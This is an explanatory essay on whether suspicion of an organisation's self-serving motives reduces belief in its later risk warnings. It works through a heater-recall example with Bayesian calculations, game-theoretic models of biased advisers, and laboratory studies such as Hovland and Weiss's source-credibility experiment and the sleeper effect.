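# How suspicion of self-serving motives affects belief in later risk warnings

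## What the question is and the terms it needs

Risk warnings often come from organisations that stand to gain or lose by them. Drug makers warn about side effects, health ministries about epidemics, and AI companies about the systems they build, and the public may reasonably ask what they gain by doing so. Researchers in social psychology, risk communication and economics have studied how such suspicion affects belief. The question here is whether people believe an organisation's next warning less once they decide that it took an earlier step for its own benefit.

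Suppose a firm recalls its best-selling electric heater, saying the thermostat can fail and start a fire. Six weeks later, it launches a new model at a higher price. A newspaper columnist points out that the recall cleared the shelves just in time for the new model, and many owners come to suspect that this was its purpose. A year later, the firm announces that the power cable on another of its heaters can overheat and asks people to unplug it. Some owners decide that this is another sales ploy and leave the heater on.

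For the story to end that way, five things have to happen:

1. The firm takes a safety action, here the recall.
2. Observers attribute a self-serving motive to it.
3. The firm loses credibility.
4. People believe its later warning less.
5. Fewer people act on that warning.

Any step in this chain may fail to lead to the next. Owners may suspect the firm of profiting from the recall but think no worse of it, because they expect firms to make money. They may distrust the firm but still believe its warning about the cable, because a neighbour's cable has scorched the carpet. Or they may doubt the warning but unplug the heater anyway, because they don't need it in June.

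Most studies test only one or two of these links, and the sections below note which. *Analysis of public responses to preparedness policies*, a survey of 2,018 people in Israel, bears on links 2 and 5. Similar shares of respondents believed the authorities were serving the public in the swine flu vaccination campaign (62.9%) and the gas mask campaign (64.4%), yet compliance with the two differed notably, so the overall level of suspicion probably does not explain the difference. In Switzerland, trust in the World Health Organization and the pharmaceutical industry fell markedly in the year after the 2009 swine flu outbreak began. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* suggests that trust may have fallen because the press reported alleged conflicts of interest between the two shortly before the second round of questions. This evidence covers links 2 and 3, but the causal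 step between them is conjecture.

Other studies concern links 3 to 5 of the chain. Those in a 2026 review, *Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation*, consistently find that people who trust health agencies more are more likely to wear masks and accept vaccines. For complex or risky technologies, the review also finds that greater trust is associated with less perceived threat. Someone who stops trusting a company might therefore believe its warnings less but fear its products more, and a survey that measures only fear would miss the drop in belief.

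Measuring each link separately helps to show where the chain breaks. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, participants rated an invented researcher's trustworthiness, then the credibility of the researcher's future findings, then their own willingness to read more. But the credibility scale included an item about using the findings in daily life, which is closer to link 5 than to link 4.

### Definitions

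A *warning* is a public statement that a harm is likely enough to call for action. A *safety action* is a costly or visible step that an organisation justifies by safety, such as a recall, a vaccination campaign or a decision to withhold a product.

*Motive attribution* is an observer's judgement of why a source spoke or acted. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report from the European Food Safety Authority, cites the risk researcher Lynn Frewer on two suspicions that contribute to distrust: that the communicator is promoting a vested interest, and that it is giving out accurate information only to protect itself. A ministry with no financial interest can still face the second suspicion.

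*Credibility* is harder to define. According to *Social web and Wikipedia* (2025), the information scientist Soo Young Rieh listed a dozen concepts that researchers have defined alongside it, among them fairness, completeness and depth. Here it means only how much a listener's belief in a claim rises when a source makes it. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 5% chance that her heater cable is dangerous. An announcement from a firm she trusts might raise that to 60%. The same announcement from a firm she suspects might still raise it, but only to 20%. Many experiments do not measure this change directly. They ask people to rate the source's honesty or skill, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute.

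*Discounting* means giving a statement less weight because something other than its truth could explain why someone made it. It is a special case of a rule, set out by the social psychologist Harold Kelley around 1970, that observers give a cause less credit for an effect when other plausible causes are present. For example, a gardener who finds the lawn wet credits the new sprinkler, but becomes less sure after reading that it rained overnight. The owners reason the same way about the recall, since either a dangerous thermostat or a warehouse full of new heaters to sell would explain it.

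A *false alarm* is a warning of harm that does not occur. In the *cry-wolf effect*, earlier false alarms make people respond less strongly to a later warning.

### Doubting competence and doubting honesty

An owner who ignores the cable warning may think that the firm's engineers cannot tell a dangerous cable from a safe one. Or she may think that they can, but that the firm is not being honest with her. Since the 1950s, researchers have largely settled on this division, usually calling the two parts expertise and trustworthiness. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) describes competence as whether a source is *able* to provide valid statements, and trustworthiness as whether it is *willing* to communicate correct information. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) write that a reliable informant must both have genuine information and intend to share it.

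*Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) introduces a questionnaire that bears on how separate the two doubts are in practice. It splits the honesty side again, into integrity (sincere, honest, fair) and benevolence (moral, responsible, considerate). In the paper's third study, 137 people read a short blog entry on neurology and used seven-point scales to rate six invented people who might have written it, four of whom are relevant here.

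| Possible author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student in his early semesters | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |
| Internationally recognised professor | 6.37 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
| Researcher facing an accusation of putting profit before drug safety | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |
| Researcher whose goal is to help patients | 5.91 | 5.67 | 5.87 |

Inexperience greatly lowered the student's rating for expertise but had little effect on the ratings for benevolence and integrity. The accusation of profit-seeking lowered all three. The accused researcher scored about four points lower on benevolence than the one devoted to patients, more than three points lower on integrity, and over a point lower on expertise, although both descriptions made him a working neurologist at a university.

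Some of that last loss may have a simpler explanation, because he was accused of releasing the drug without adequately researching its adverse effects, and a reader could take that as poor science as well as greed. He is also compared with a near-saint rather than an ordinary researcher, and every participant saw all six authors, which probably sharpened the contrasts. The study covers links 2 and 3, but participants did not rate a later warning from the accused man. Still, an accusation alone, without any finding against him, was enough for participants to judge his integrity far below the student's.

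The two doubts need different answers. If owners think the engineers are careless, the firm can publish better tests. If they think the firm picks the tests that suit it, more tests from the same laboratory will not help much.

In an intermediate case, the firm's managers may sincerely believe that the old heater was dangerous, but partly because they wanted to sell the new one. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, distinguish perceived bias from perceived untrustworthiness and suggest that some earlier researchers conflated the two.

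### Trust in a source and belief in a claim

Distrusting the firm is different from disbelieving the cable warning. Sperber and colleagues describe two kinds of vigilance, one over whom to believe and one over what to believe, and each can operate without the other. Some statements give listeners reason to believe them whoever the speaker is. Examples are a logical proof and a sentence in French that shows the speaker knows some French. Heater owners can similarly check the warning for themselves if they can see that the cable's plastic has browned. For most risks that call for an expert warning, listeners have no such check and must rely more on trust in the source.

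Trust can also depend on the topic and the circumstances. In an example from the same paper, people can generally rely on Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. By that standard, the owners should ask whether the firm gains anything from *this* warning, since it may have no new cable to sell. But judging each statement this way takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues note that people commonly rely on a general impression of the source instead. This is one way suspicion about the recall can spread to an unrelated warning.

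A source's credibility can also be negative, meaning that its support makes a claim less convincing than if no source were named. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, had 99 people rate how convincing various claims were, from 0 to 10, and then rate them again after learning who had made them. Reliable sources raised the ratings by about 1.8 points, while unreliable sources lowered them by about 0.7. When the team repeated the experiment with online workers, the rise was 2.2 points and the fall was 1.7.

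A companion experiment asked 131 people to rate the source before and after hearing the claim. An expected claim raised the source's perceived reliability by about half a point, and an unexpected one lowered it by about 1.1. The repeat confirmed the rise but was inconclusive about the fall. These results don't isolate the effect of motive. For example, one of the unreliable sources was a drug addict who recommended valium for a cough, and a participant could have doubted his medical knowledge, his motive for recommending valium or both. The results do suggest that any warning about an unfamiliar danger, which is unexpected almost by definition, may reduce trust in the source before anyone questions its motive.

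### False alarms and suspected motives

The best-known story about lost credibility combines two reasons to disbelieve a warning. In the Library of Congress's *The Shepherd Boy & the Wolf*, the boy shouts when there is no wolf so that he can laugh at the villagers who come running. When a wolf does come, nobody helps, and he loses a great many sheep. The closing moral is about liars, but the villagers stayed home both because his earlier alarms were false and because they had a low opinion of his reasons for raising them.

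False alarms and self-serving motives can occur separately, as two variations on the boy who cried wolf show. In the first, a short-sighted boy honestly mistakes large dogs for wolves and shouts whenever one crosses the hill. In the second, the boy shouts only when there is a wolf, but his father sells wolf traps and profits from every alarm. The village may come to resent the second boy even though he has never been wrong.

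Honest false alarms are common because engineers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low, so as to miss as few dangerous events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that most alarms are false as a result. Operators may then trust the system less and respond more slowly or less often, without suspecting any motive behind the alarms. Sperber and colleagues cite field research showing a similar effect in vervet and rhesus monkeys, which stopped acting on alarm calls from an individual that had called falsely several times. They think the simplest explanation is that the other monkeys had come to treat the calls as noise. How strongly false alarms weaken human responses is disputed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports mixed results in driving studies, and *Reconsidering The "Conventional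 Wisdom"* challenges the usual assumption about how false alarms affect responses to weather warnings.

A false alarm does not always discredit the warner. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano where the authorities evacuated people in 1976–77 but the feared eruption did not follow. The evacuation was later judged to have been the right decision. By contrast, failures to warn before the eruptions at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 brought lasting criticism. An organisation that keeps quiet to avoid looking self-interested therefore risks its credibility too.

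In the heater case, the effects of an apparent false alarm and a suspected motive are hard to separate. If the recall works, no thermostat starts a fire, and owners see a scare that came to nothing. A 2025 systematic review of disease warning systems, *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate-Informed Early Warning*, describes the same problem, in which the absence of an outbreak after successful prevention can make people sceptical of the warning and less willing to comply next time. Owners who see no fires may then look for another reason for the recall, and the columnist has already suggested one. If these owners ignore the cable warning, a researcher cannot tell from that alone whether the apparent false alarm or the suspected motive was the cause.

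### When the suspicion is correct and so is the warning

A thermostat can be unsafe even if recalling it is profitable, just as a sprinkler can work while it rains. The heater may have been a fire risk, and the firm may also have welcomed the chance to replace it. The fault could even explain both, if the engineers found it first and designed the new model to remove it. The columnist would then be right about the timing but wrong to conclude that there was no danger.

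The owners' suspicion is still reasonable. Sperber and colleagues observe that a communicator who wants to produce a certain effect does best by choosing the message most likely to produce it, whether true or false. A firm that gains from a recall might announce one when there is no fault, so its announcement is weaker evidence of a fault than the same announcement from a firm that only loses from a recall. The next section uses probability to show how much weaker.

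An owner can allow correctly for the firm's interests when judging its warning and still go to sleep beside a cable that catches fire. To show that listeners made a mistake, a study therefore needs evidence both that their belief fell and of how often warnings from such sources proved true.

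## What a listener should infer when a warner has something to gain

Suppose the heater firm announces that one of its power cables can overheat. Before the announcement, an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the cable is dangerous. How much her belief should rise depends on how often a firm like this one would make the same announcement about a safe cable.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an exact answer if she can describe two kinds of firm in numbers. A sincere firm warns 90% of the time when a cable is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe, because its engineers sometimes make mistakes. A self-serving firm, which wants to sell replacement cables, warns 90% of the time whether or not the cable is dangerous. These figures are invented, and some of the calculations below use different ones to see how the answer changes.

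### The arithmetic of suspicion

Of 1,000 hypothetical cable designs, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. A sincere firm would warn about 90 of the dangerous designs and 90 of the safe ones. Half of its warnings would be true, so if the owner knows the firm is sincere, a warning should raise her belief that a design is dangerous from 10% to 50%. The strength of this evidence is measured by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a warning if the design is dangerous divided by the probability of a warning if it is safe. Here it is 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9.

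A self-serving firm would warn about 90 of the dangerous designs and 810 of the safe ones. So 10% of its warnings would be true, and the owner already thought there was a 10% chance that the design was dangerous. She learns nothing from the warning because its likelihood ratio is 1.

Usually she doesn't know which kind of firm she is dealing with. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that it is self-serving. Either kind of firm warns about a dangerous cable 90% of the time. For a safe cable, the chance of a warning is

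(0.80 × 0.10) + (0.20 × 0.90) = 0.26.

She should therefore expect warnings about 90 of the 100 dangerous designs and 234 of the 900 safe ones. About 28% of the warnings (90 ÷ 324) would be true. A one-in-five suspicion has cut the effect of the warning by more than half, from a rise of 40 percentage points to 18.

Now suppose an independent laboratory tests the cable and finds it safe. Of the 234 false alarms she expected, 162 would come from a self-serving firm and 72 from a sincere one. She should now think it 162 ÷ 234, or about 69%, likely that the firm is self-serving. When the firm warns about a different product, which she again thinks is 10% likely to be dangerous, the chance of such a warning about a safe product is

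(0.31 × 0.10) + (0.69 × 0.90) = 0.65.

That makes about 588 false warnings for every 90 true ones, so her belief rises only to about 13%.

| What the owner thinks of the firm | Chance that it warns about a safe product | Likelihood ratio | Her belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly sincere | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 20% likely to be self-serving | 26% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 69% likely to be self-serving, after one false alarm | 65% | 1.4 | 13% |
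| Certainly self-serving | 90% | 1 | 10% |

A second source can restore much of the belief lost to suspicion. Suppose a consumer group, which the owner knows to be sincere and as accurate as a sincere firm, runs its own tests and also warns about the product. Her 13% equals odds of about 0.153 to 1. Multiplying by the group's likelihood ratio of 9 gives 1.38 to 1, or about 58%. The group's warning alone would have raised her estimate to 50%, so the firm's warning still adds eight points. But if the group had only repeated the firm's press release, she would have had no reason to raise her estimate above 13%.

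One false alarm does not reduce a firm's credibility if the owner is certain that the firm is sincere. She already expected its engineers to be wrong about one safe cable in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies her prior probability that the firm is self-serving, which is zero, so it remains zero after the laboratory's finding. The firm's next warning again raises her estimate of the chance that a cable is unsafe to 50%.

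This result also requires her to be certain about the engineers' skill. Suppose she is sure that the firm is honest but thinks there is a 20% chance that its engineers are careless and warn 90% of the time whether or not there is a danger. Every number in the table stays the same, because the calculation depends only on how often a source raises false alarms, not on whether carelessness or profit causes them. The cause does affect how far her doubt should spread to warnings about other products. Engineers who misjudge cables may be good with thermostats, while a firm that scares people to sell cables might well do the same to sell thermostats.

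In this example, a warning that proves correct does not change the owner's suspicion of the firm, because sincere and self-serving firms warn about dangerous products equally often. Her suspicion falls when the firm says nothing about a safe product, which a sincere firm does 90% of the time and a self-serving one only 10%. One such silence would bring her suspicion from 69% back down to 20%, but few people notice when a firm does not give a warning.

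The newspaper columnist can damage the firm's credibility as much as the laboratory can. If the column about the profitable recall persuades the owner that the firm is 69% likely to be self-serving, its next warning raises her estimate of the chance that the cable is dangerous to only 13%, even if the firm has never raised a false alarm. She should probably still unplug the heater, since a 13% chance of danger justifies such an easy precaution. The next section covers experiments on whether real people weigh sources in anything like this way.

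### When both sides know about the bias

So far the owner has not known what the firm wants, but knowing would not fully solve her problem. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) studied a sender who knows the facts and a receiver who must act on the sender's message, when both know how far their interests differ. In effect, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as their interests come closer together. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such outcomes exist, but confirmed the theorem with a new proof.

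A standard example shows why the report becomes so coarse. The severity of a cable fault is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The owner wants her level of precaution to equal the severity. The firm wants it to be 0.1 higher, perhaps because cautious owners buy more replacement cables. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the level of precaution she takes and the level that party wants.

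Exact reports cannot last, because if owners believed them, a firm with a fault of 0.5 would report 0.6. Once owners learned to subtract 0.1, the firm would report 0.7 to get the same response, and so on.

Suppose instead that the firm says only "minor" or "serious", and that the line between them is at *x*. An owner who hears "minor" knows that the severity is between 0 and *x*, so she chooses the midpoint, *x*/2. If she hears "serious", she chooses (1 + *x*)/2. A firm whose fault lies exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two words, or it would move the line. Its preferred response, *x* + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between her two possible responses:

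*x* + 0.1 = *x*/2 + 0.25, so *x* = 0.3.

The owner learns only whether the severity is below or above 0.3, and responds with 0.15 if it is below and 0.65 if it is above. The firm has no reason to lie about which it is. With a fault of 0.2, for example, it would like a response of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "minor".

A third word, such as "moderate", would not work. Because the firm's bias is upward, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three ranges would then need a total length of more than 1.2, and only 1 is available. If the bias is 0.25 or more, even two ranges do not fit and the firm can communicate nothing. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides, derives the general rule for a sender with a downward bias, which would put the line at 0.7.

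Two words still remove 63% of the expected squared error the owner would have with none. "Minor" covers 30% of the scale and "serious" covers 70%, so a firm that benefits from alarm tells the owner more when it calls a fault minor than when it calls one serious.

### Building a reputation and spending it

A firm that expects to issue more warnings has something to lose by lying. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considered a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge them only from the speaker's actions. The speaker benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, but may at some point also benefit from exploiting that reputation.

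For example, suppose that being believed is worth £10 million to the heater firm over the next few years, and that the firm would lose this by issuing a bogus recall. It does better to stay honest if the bogus recall would earn £3 million, but to lie if it would earn £20 million. Its record would be equally spotless in both cases, so the owner should ask whether the firm has told the truth when a lie would have earned it as much as one would now. Ten years of honest notices about loose screws are weak evidence about a recall that clears the warehouse for a new model, because the firm had little to gain by lying about the screws.

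In Sobel's version, the adviser knows the truth, so it cannot pass off a lie as an honest mistake. In 1992, the economists Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque instead gave the adviser information that is usually but not always right. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, summarises that a bad adviser in their model sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

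Dishonest warnings are harder to detect when sincere firms also make mistakes. In the worked example, one false alarm raised the owner's suspicion from 20% to 69%. It would have raised it to 100% if sincere firms never made mistakes, but only to 43% if they warned about 30% of safe products. When a danger is harder to judge, a single false alarm is weaker evidence about the warner's motives, so a manipulator can continue for longer. A clever manipulator would also stay quiet about a few safe products after each lie, because each silence would restore some of the lost trust.

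Bénabou and Laroque were writing about financial markets, where a false warning can bring a direct profit. Klumpp (2006), in *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders*, describes a trader who has good news about an asset but first sells it and then announces bad news. The price falls, and the trader profits by buying the asset back cheaply, then profits again when the good news comes out. Traders who understand this scheme will ignore the announcement. Klumpp explains that a single opportunist can be believed only if there is a significant chance that the speaker is honest by nature, or if the situation is repeated so that a reputation is worth having.

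Klumpp's own result is more encouraging. When enough traders have independent information, no single announcement moves the price much, and each trader does best to trade on what they believe and then report it truthfully. Their reports are credible about whether their news is good or bad, but not about how certain they are, because a trader who has bought would always claim to be very certain. This supports listening to several informed warners instead of one, but it would not help if every heater firm profited from the same scare. Klumpp's traders, by contrast, can bet either way, so each gains by pushing the price towards what they believe to be true.

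### Honest advisers who keep quiet

These models assume that good advisers tell the truth. Morris dropped that assumption and found that suspicion can silence people who have no bias. His opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. If she says so, a policymaker may suspect her of racism and discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgement, even if she cares only about making her future advice useful.

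In Morris's model, the world is in one of two states, 0 or 1, which can stand for "safe" and "dangerous". An adviser gets a usually correct signal about the state and sends a message to a decision maker. A good adviser wants the same outcome as the decision maker, while a bad adviser always wants more action. After the decision, everyone learns the true state, and the decision maker revises their opinion of the adviser before asking for advice a second time.

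Suppose that the signal is right 75% of the time, that good advisers report it truthfully and bad advisers always warn, and that the decision maker initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the adviser is bad. Morris's formulas then give these results:

- If the adviser warns and the danger is real, the suspicion rises to 25%. A good adviser would have warned only 75% of the time, and a bad one would have warned for certain.
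- If the adviser warns and there is no danger, it rises to 50%.
- If the adviser says there is no danger, it falls to zero, even if the danger turns out to be real.

A warning that turns out to be right still damages the warner's reputation, though less than one that turns out to be wrong. Morris proves that this holds whenever the messages carry any information, because the bad adviser must then warn more often than the good one. In the heater example, a true warning did not hurt the firm's reputation, but only because both kinds of firm warned equally often about real dangers.

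An honest adviser who sees signs of danger must therefore choose between a better decision now and more influence later. If the later decision is important enough relative to the present one, honest advisers start to withhold warnings to look unbiased. This makes a warning look even more suspicious, so biased advisers gain less by issuing one and begin to hold back too, until the messages convey no information. Morris notes that this complete breakdown is certain only when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

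An engineer at the heater firm might reason in the same way. She finds a small fault in a plug, knows that customers already suspect the firm of inventing recalls, and decides not to warn them so that they will be more likely to believe her about a serious fault. If customers instead suspected the firm of hiding faults, she might warn them about trivial problems to prove her independence. In either case customers lose information, and a researcher who measured only how much they believe the warnings they receive would miss that loss.

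Morris also identifies two benefits of suspicion. Bad advisers give less biased advice because they fear exposure, and decision makers learn whom to trust. Whether these benefits outweigh the information that good advisers withhold depends on the model's parameter values. His most pessimistic result depends on several assumptions. If an adviser's information were perfect, or if she could later prove what she had seen, concern for her reputation could keep her honest. A good adviser would also be more likely to tell the truth if she valued honesty for its own sake. And a warning damages her reputation because the decision maker knows which way a bad adviser would lean. In the models of Sobel and of Bénabou and Laroque, the bad adviser wants the opposite of whatever is right, so neither message looks more suspicious and a good adviser can always tell the truth without damaging her reputation.

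### When the motive is relevant

The columnist who points to the new heater is making an *ad hominem* argument, which responds to a claim by attacking the person who made it. Many logic textbooks call this a fallacy. In the textbook account that Hitchcock summarises in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the circumstantial form alleges that self-interest or dogmatic bias lies behind the claim. The philosopher Douglas Walton used "circumstantial" more narrowly, for the charge that people's circumstances or conduct contradict what they argue, and treated the charge of bias as a separate type.

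According to Scientific American, Walton regarded arguments that criticize the person as usually fallacious, but legitimate when the criticism bears, directly or indirectly, on the point at issue. Hitchcock, as his title suggests, goes further and denies that such arguments are a distinct fallacy.

A warner's motive matters when the listener is relying on the warner's word. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a seashell in someone's pocket. If he shows it to you, you believe it is there because you have seen it, but if he only tells you about it, you believe it because he said so. A speaker who asserts something claims enough authority for others to accept it, so it is fair to ask what he stands to gain.

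A warner's motives matter much less when listeners can check the evidence. Suppose that the insulation turns brown on 80% of dangerous cables and 5% of safe ones, and that the owner can look this up in an independent manual. If she finds that her cable is brown, her belief that it is dangerous should rise from 10% to 64%. Dismissing this evidence because the firm that told her to look profits from replacements would be a fallacy, since the colour of the insulation does not depend on the firm's motives.

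Even when the motive is relevant, listeners can easily infer too much from it. If the firm is certainly self-serving, its warning leaves the owner's estimate of the danger at 10%, where it began, and any chance that the firm is sincere raises that estimate. The warning would be a reason to think the cable safer only if the firm warned more often about safe cables than about dangerous ones, as an enemy might.

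Having a motive also doesn't mean acting on it. The columnist has something to gain too, since scandals sell newspapers. How much a listener should believe a claim depends on how often the source would make it if it were false. Suppose the threat of prosecution deters self-serving firms, so they warn about only 30% of safe cables instead of 90%. If the owner starts with the same 20% suspicion that the firm is self-serving, a warning would now raise her estimate of the chance that the cable is unsafe to 42%, rather than 28%.

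One problem with dividing testimony from evidence in this way is that a biased source can choose which evidence to show. If the firm tests ten safe cables, and each has a 5% chance of failing by accident, there is a 40% chance that it will have at least one failure to publish. Even if the result is genuine and anyone can inspect the burnt cable, the owner doesn't know whether other cables passed the test. Economists study this problem separately from lying, though the source's interests matter in both cases. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which people can withhold information but not lie with models, like Crawford and Sobel's, in which they can say anything without penalty.

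Most people also cannot check most evidence. An owner who reads a laboratory report is trusting the laboratory, and perhaps whoever paid for it. Evidence that an electrical engineer could evaluate is often just more testimony to the owner. It therefore matters whether someone without the firm's interests has checked the evidence, which is why the consumer group's own tests were so useful in the worked example.

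It is also unclear how suspicious a listener should be to start with, and Sperber and colleagues describe a long dispute about this. John Locke thought that other people's opinions did not give us knowledge even when they were true. Thomas Reid thought we were entitled to believe what others tell us, and the contemporary philosopher Tyler Burge similarly defends accepting an intelligible claim unless there are stronger reasons not to. In the heater example, the dispute is about where the starting figure of 20% came from. Reid's view suggests a much lower figure, but it should not be zero, because an owner who starts at zero can never become suspicious, however many safe cables the firm warns her about.

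Sperber and colleagues think trust depends on constant low-level vigilance. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust each other not to collide because everyone is watching a little. Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show instead that people automatically believe what they hear and reject it only afterwards. Participants read sentences about made-up facts, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then learned whether each was true or false. Those distracted at that moment tended to remember false sentences as true. But a later team found no automatic belief in statements whose falsehood would matter to participants, such as "Patrick is a good father". It would presumably also matter to listeners if a warning about a heater in their own bedroom were false.

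Vigilance does not make people good at judging who is honest. Sperber and colleagues report that even trained observers struggle to detect lies from behaviour, including the lies of three-year-olds. They also describe a study in which people judged strangers' trustworthiness from photographs. Judgements made after a tenth of a second correlated strongly (0.73) with those made with no time limit, which suggests that people form such impressions fast and on very little evidence. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has challenged the theory's basic claims. In reply, Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, maintained that listeners' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. If so, suspicion may be better at deterring lies than at catching a particular liar.

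Understanding the logic may not correct the error either. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. An owner might look at the browned plastic, agree that the firm's profits have nothing to do with it, and still feel less worried than she should.

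### Warnings that never come true or false

All the models of reputation described here assume that the truth later becomes known. In Morris's model the decision maker observes the true state after acting, and in Klumpp's the value of the asset becomes public. Many real warnings are never clearly confirmed or refuted. A firm may say that a cable could fail within thirty years, or a health ministry may warn of an epidemic without giving a date.

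The worked example shows how this hurts the firm. Across all 1,000 designs, a sincere firm warns 18% of the time and a self-serving firm 90% of the time, so a warning is evidence of a self-serving firm even before anyone knows if it is true. If the owner initially thought there was a 20% chance that the firm was self-serving, the warning alone should raise her suspicion to about 56%. Learning that the danger was real would bring it back down to 20%, and learning that it was a false alarm would raise it to 69%. If she never finds out, her suspicion stays at 56%, and the firm's next warning leaves her only about 16% sure that the danger is real. That is slightly above the 13% that would follow a proven false alarm, and well below the 28% that would follow a warning that proved correct.

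The same thing can happen when a warning succeeds, since a cable that everyone unplugs starts no fires whether or not it was dangerous. An owner who understands this will treat the warning as unresolved and stay at 56%, while one who takes the absence of fires as proof of a false alarm will go to 69%. With these numbers, the mistake makes little difference to belief in the next warning, and most of the damage occurs because the first warning is never confirmed. A sincere firm that prevented a hundred fires is then in almost the same position as a firm that made up the danger.

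Counting fires is a poor way to measure a warner's record, because the most effective warnings prevent fires and would therefore look like the worst ones. Investigators can sometimes check a warning by seeing what happens to the heaters of owners who ignore it. The firm can also give the cables it has collected to an independent laboratory, which can test whether they overheat. An evacuated volcano or an epidemic that a vaccination campaign may have prevented can't be tested this way, so the listener may have to judge the warner's motives without ever learning whether the warning was right.

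## Laboratory experiments on suspected motives

Bayes' rule shows how far an owner's belief should fall if she suspects the heater firm wants to sell cables. To test how people actually respond to such suspicions, psychologists give several groups the same message and vary only what each group knows about the speaker. Any difference in how far the groups' opinions move should then come from what they think of the speaker.

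### One article, two bylines

During the Second World War, American soldiers who thought an army film was propaganda changed their opinions less after watching it than soldiers who thought it was meant to inform. The difference may have come from suspicion of the motives behind the film or from the suspicious soldiers' general distrust of the media. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, avoided this ambiguity by choosing the source themselves.

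Students in a Yale history course read a booklet of four articles, each ending with the name of its author or publication. Each article named a source that most of the class had rated trustworthy in some booklets and one that few trusted in others. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class trusted, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% trusted. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately after and four weeks later, and 61 attended all three sessions.

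The table gives the net shift straight after reading, which is the percentage of readers who moved towards the article's position minus the percentage who moved away from it.

| Topic | Trusted source | Net shift | Distrusted source | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | Robert Oppenheimer | 36.0% | Pravda | 0.0% |
| Blame for a steel shortage | A national planning bulletin | 22.9% | An anti-union columnist | −3.8% |
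| Antihistamines without prescription | A medical journal | 22.6% | A mass-market picture magazine | 13.3% |
| The future of cinemas | Fortune magazine | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The gap is wide for submarines and steel, where the distrusted source had an obvious political stake. It is small for antihistamines and slightly reversed for cinemas, where students probably doubted the distrusted source's competence rather than its motives. This would fit the idea that suspicion of a speaker's motives reduces persuasion more than doubts about the speaker's competence do. But each figure is based on only 25 to 36 readers, and Hovland and Weiss did not try to explain the differences between topics.

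The students learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, answering 82% and 84% of factual questions correctly. Hovland and Weiss described the distrustful reader's attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

Nobody in the experiment read an unsigned article, so the results can't show whether Oppenheimer's name made the article more persuasive or Pravda's made it less so. Kumkale and Albarracín's later review, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), suggests that such differences come mostly from distrust. It combined 72 sets of results from experiments in which people had some reason to doubt a message. Messages from trusted sources were no more persuasive than messages with no source information. Readers seem to give an unknown writer the benefit of the doubt, much as Thomas Reid thought they were entitled to.

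### The sleeper effect

Four weeks after the Yale students read the articles, the gap had disappeared. Those who had read a trusted source had moved back towards their old opinions by a net 10.7%, while those who had read a distrusted one had moved a further 7.4% towards the article's position. Researchers call this delayed rise in a doubted message's persuasiveness the *sleeper effect*. The usual explanation is that people stop connecting the argument with their reason for doubting it. A reader may still be able to name Pravda as the source if asked, but no longer thinks of it when submarines come up.

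The effect is weaker than this first result suggests. Kumkale and Albarracín measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread. Over time, agreement with trusted messages fell by 0.21, and agreement with doubted messages rose by 0.08. However, people who had read no message also drifted by 0.08, so on average the doubted messages did not become more persuasive. A real rise, of about 0.25, appeared only when readers learned the reason for doubt after reading the message and were able and motivated to think about it.

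An owner who studied the recall notice and saw the newspaper column six weeks later would meet those conditions. By the following year, she might remember that old thermostats can start fires but forget that a columnist had doubted it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a 2021 study of fake-news warnings, raises a similar possibility about articles tagged as "disputed", which readers may see again without the tag when a friend shares them.

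The sleeper effect concerns belief in an old message, and people can recover that belief without trusting the messenger any more than before. It would do little for the firm's next warning, because the cable announcement has the firm's name on it. In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland reminded some people of the distrusted speaker's identity just before asking for their opinions a second time. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated that agreement fell by 0.21 in that group and rose by 0.11 among those who got no reminder, though neither change is clearly different from zero.

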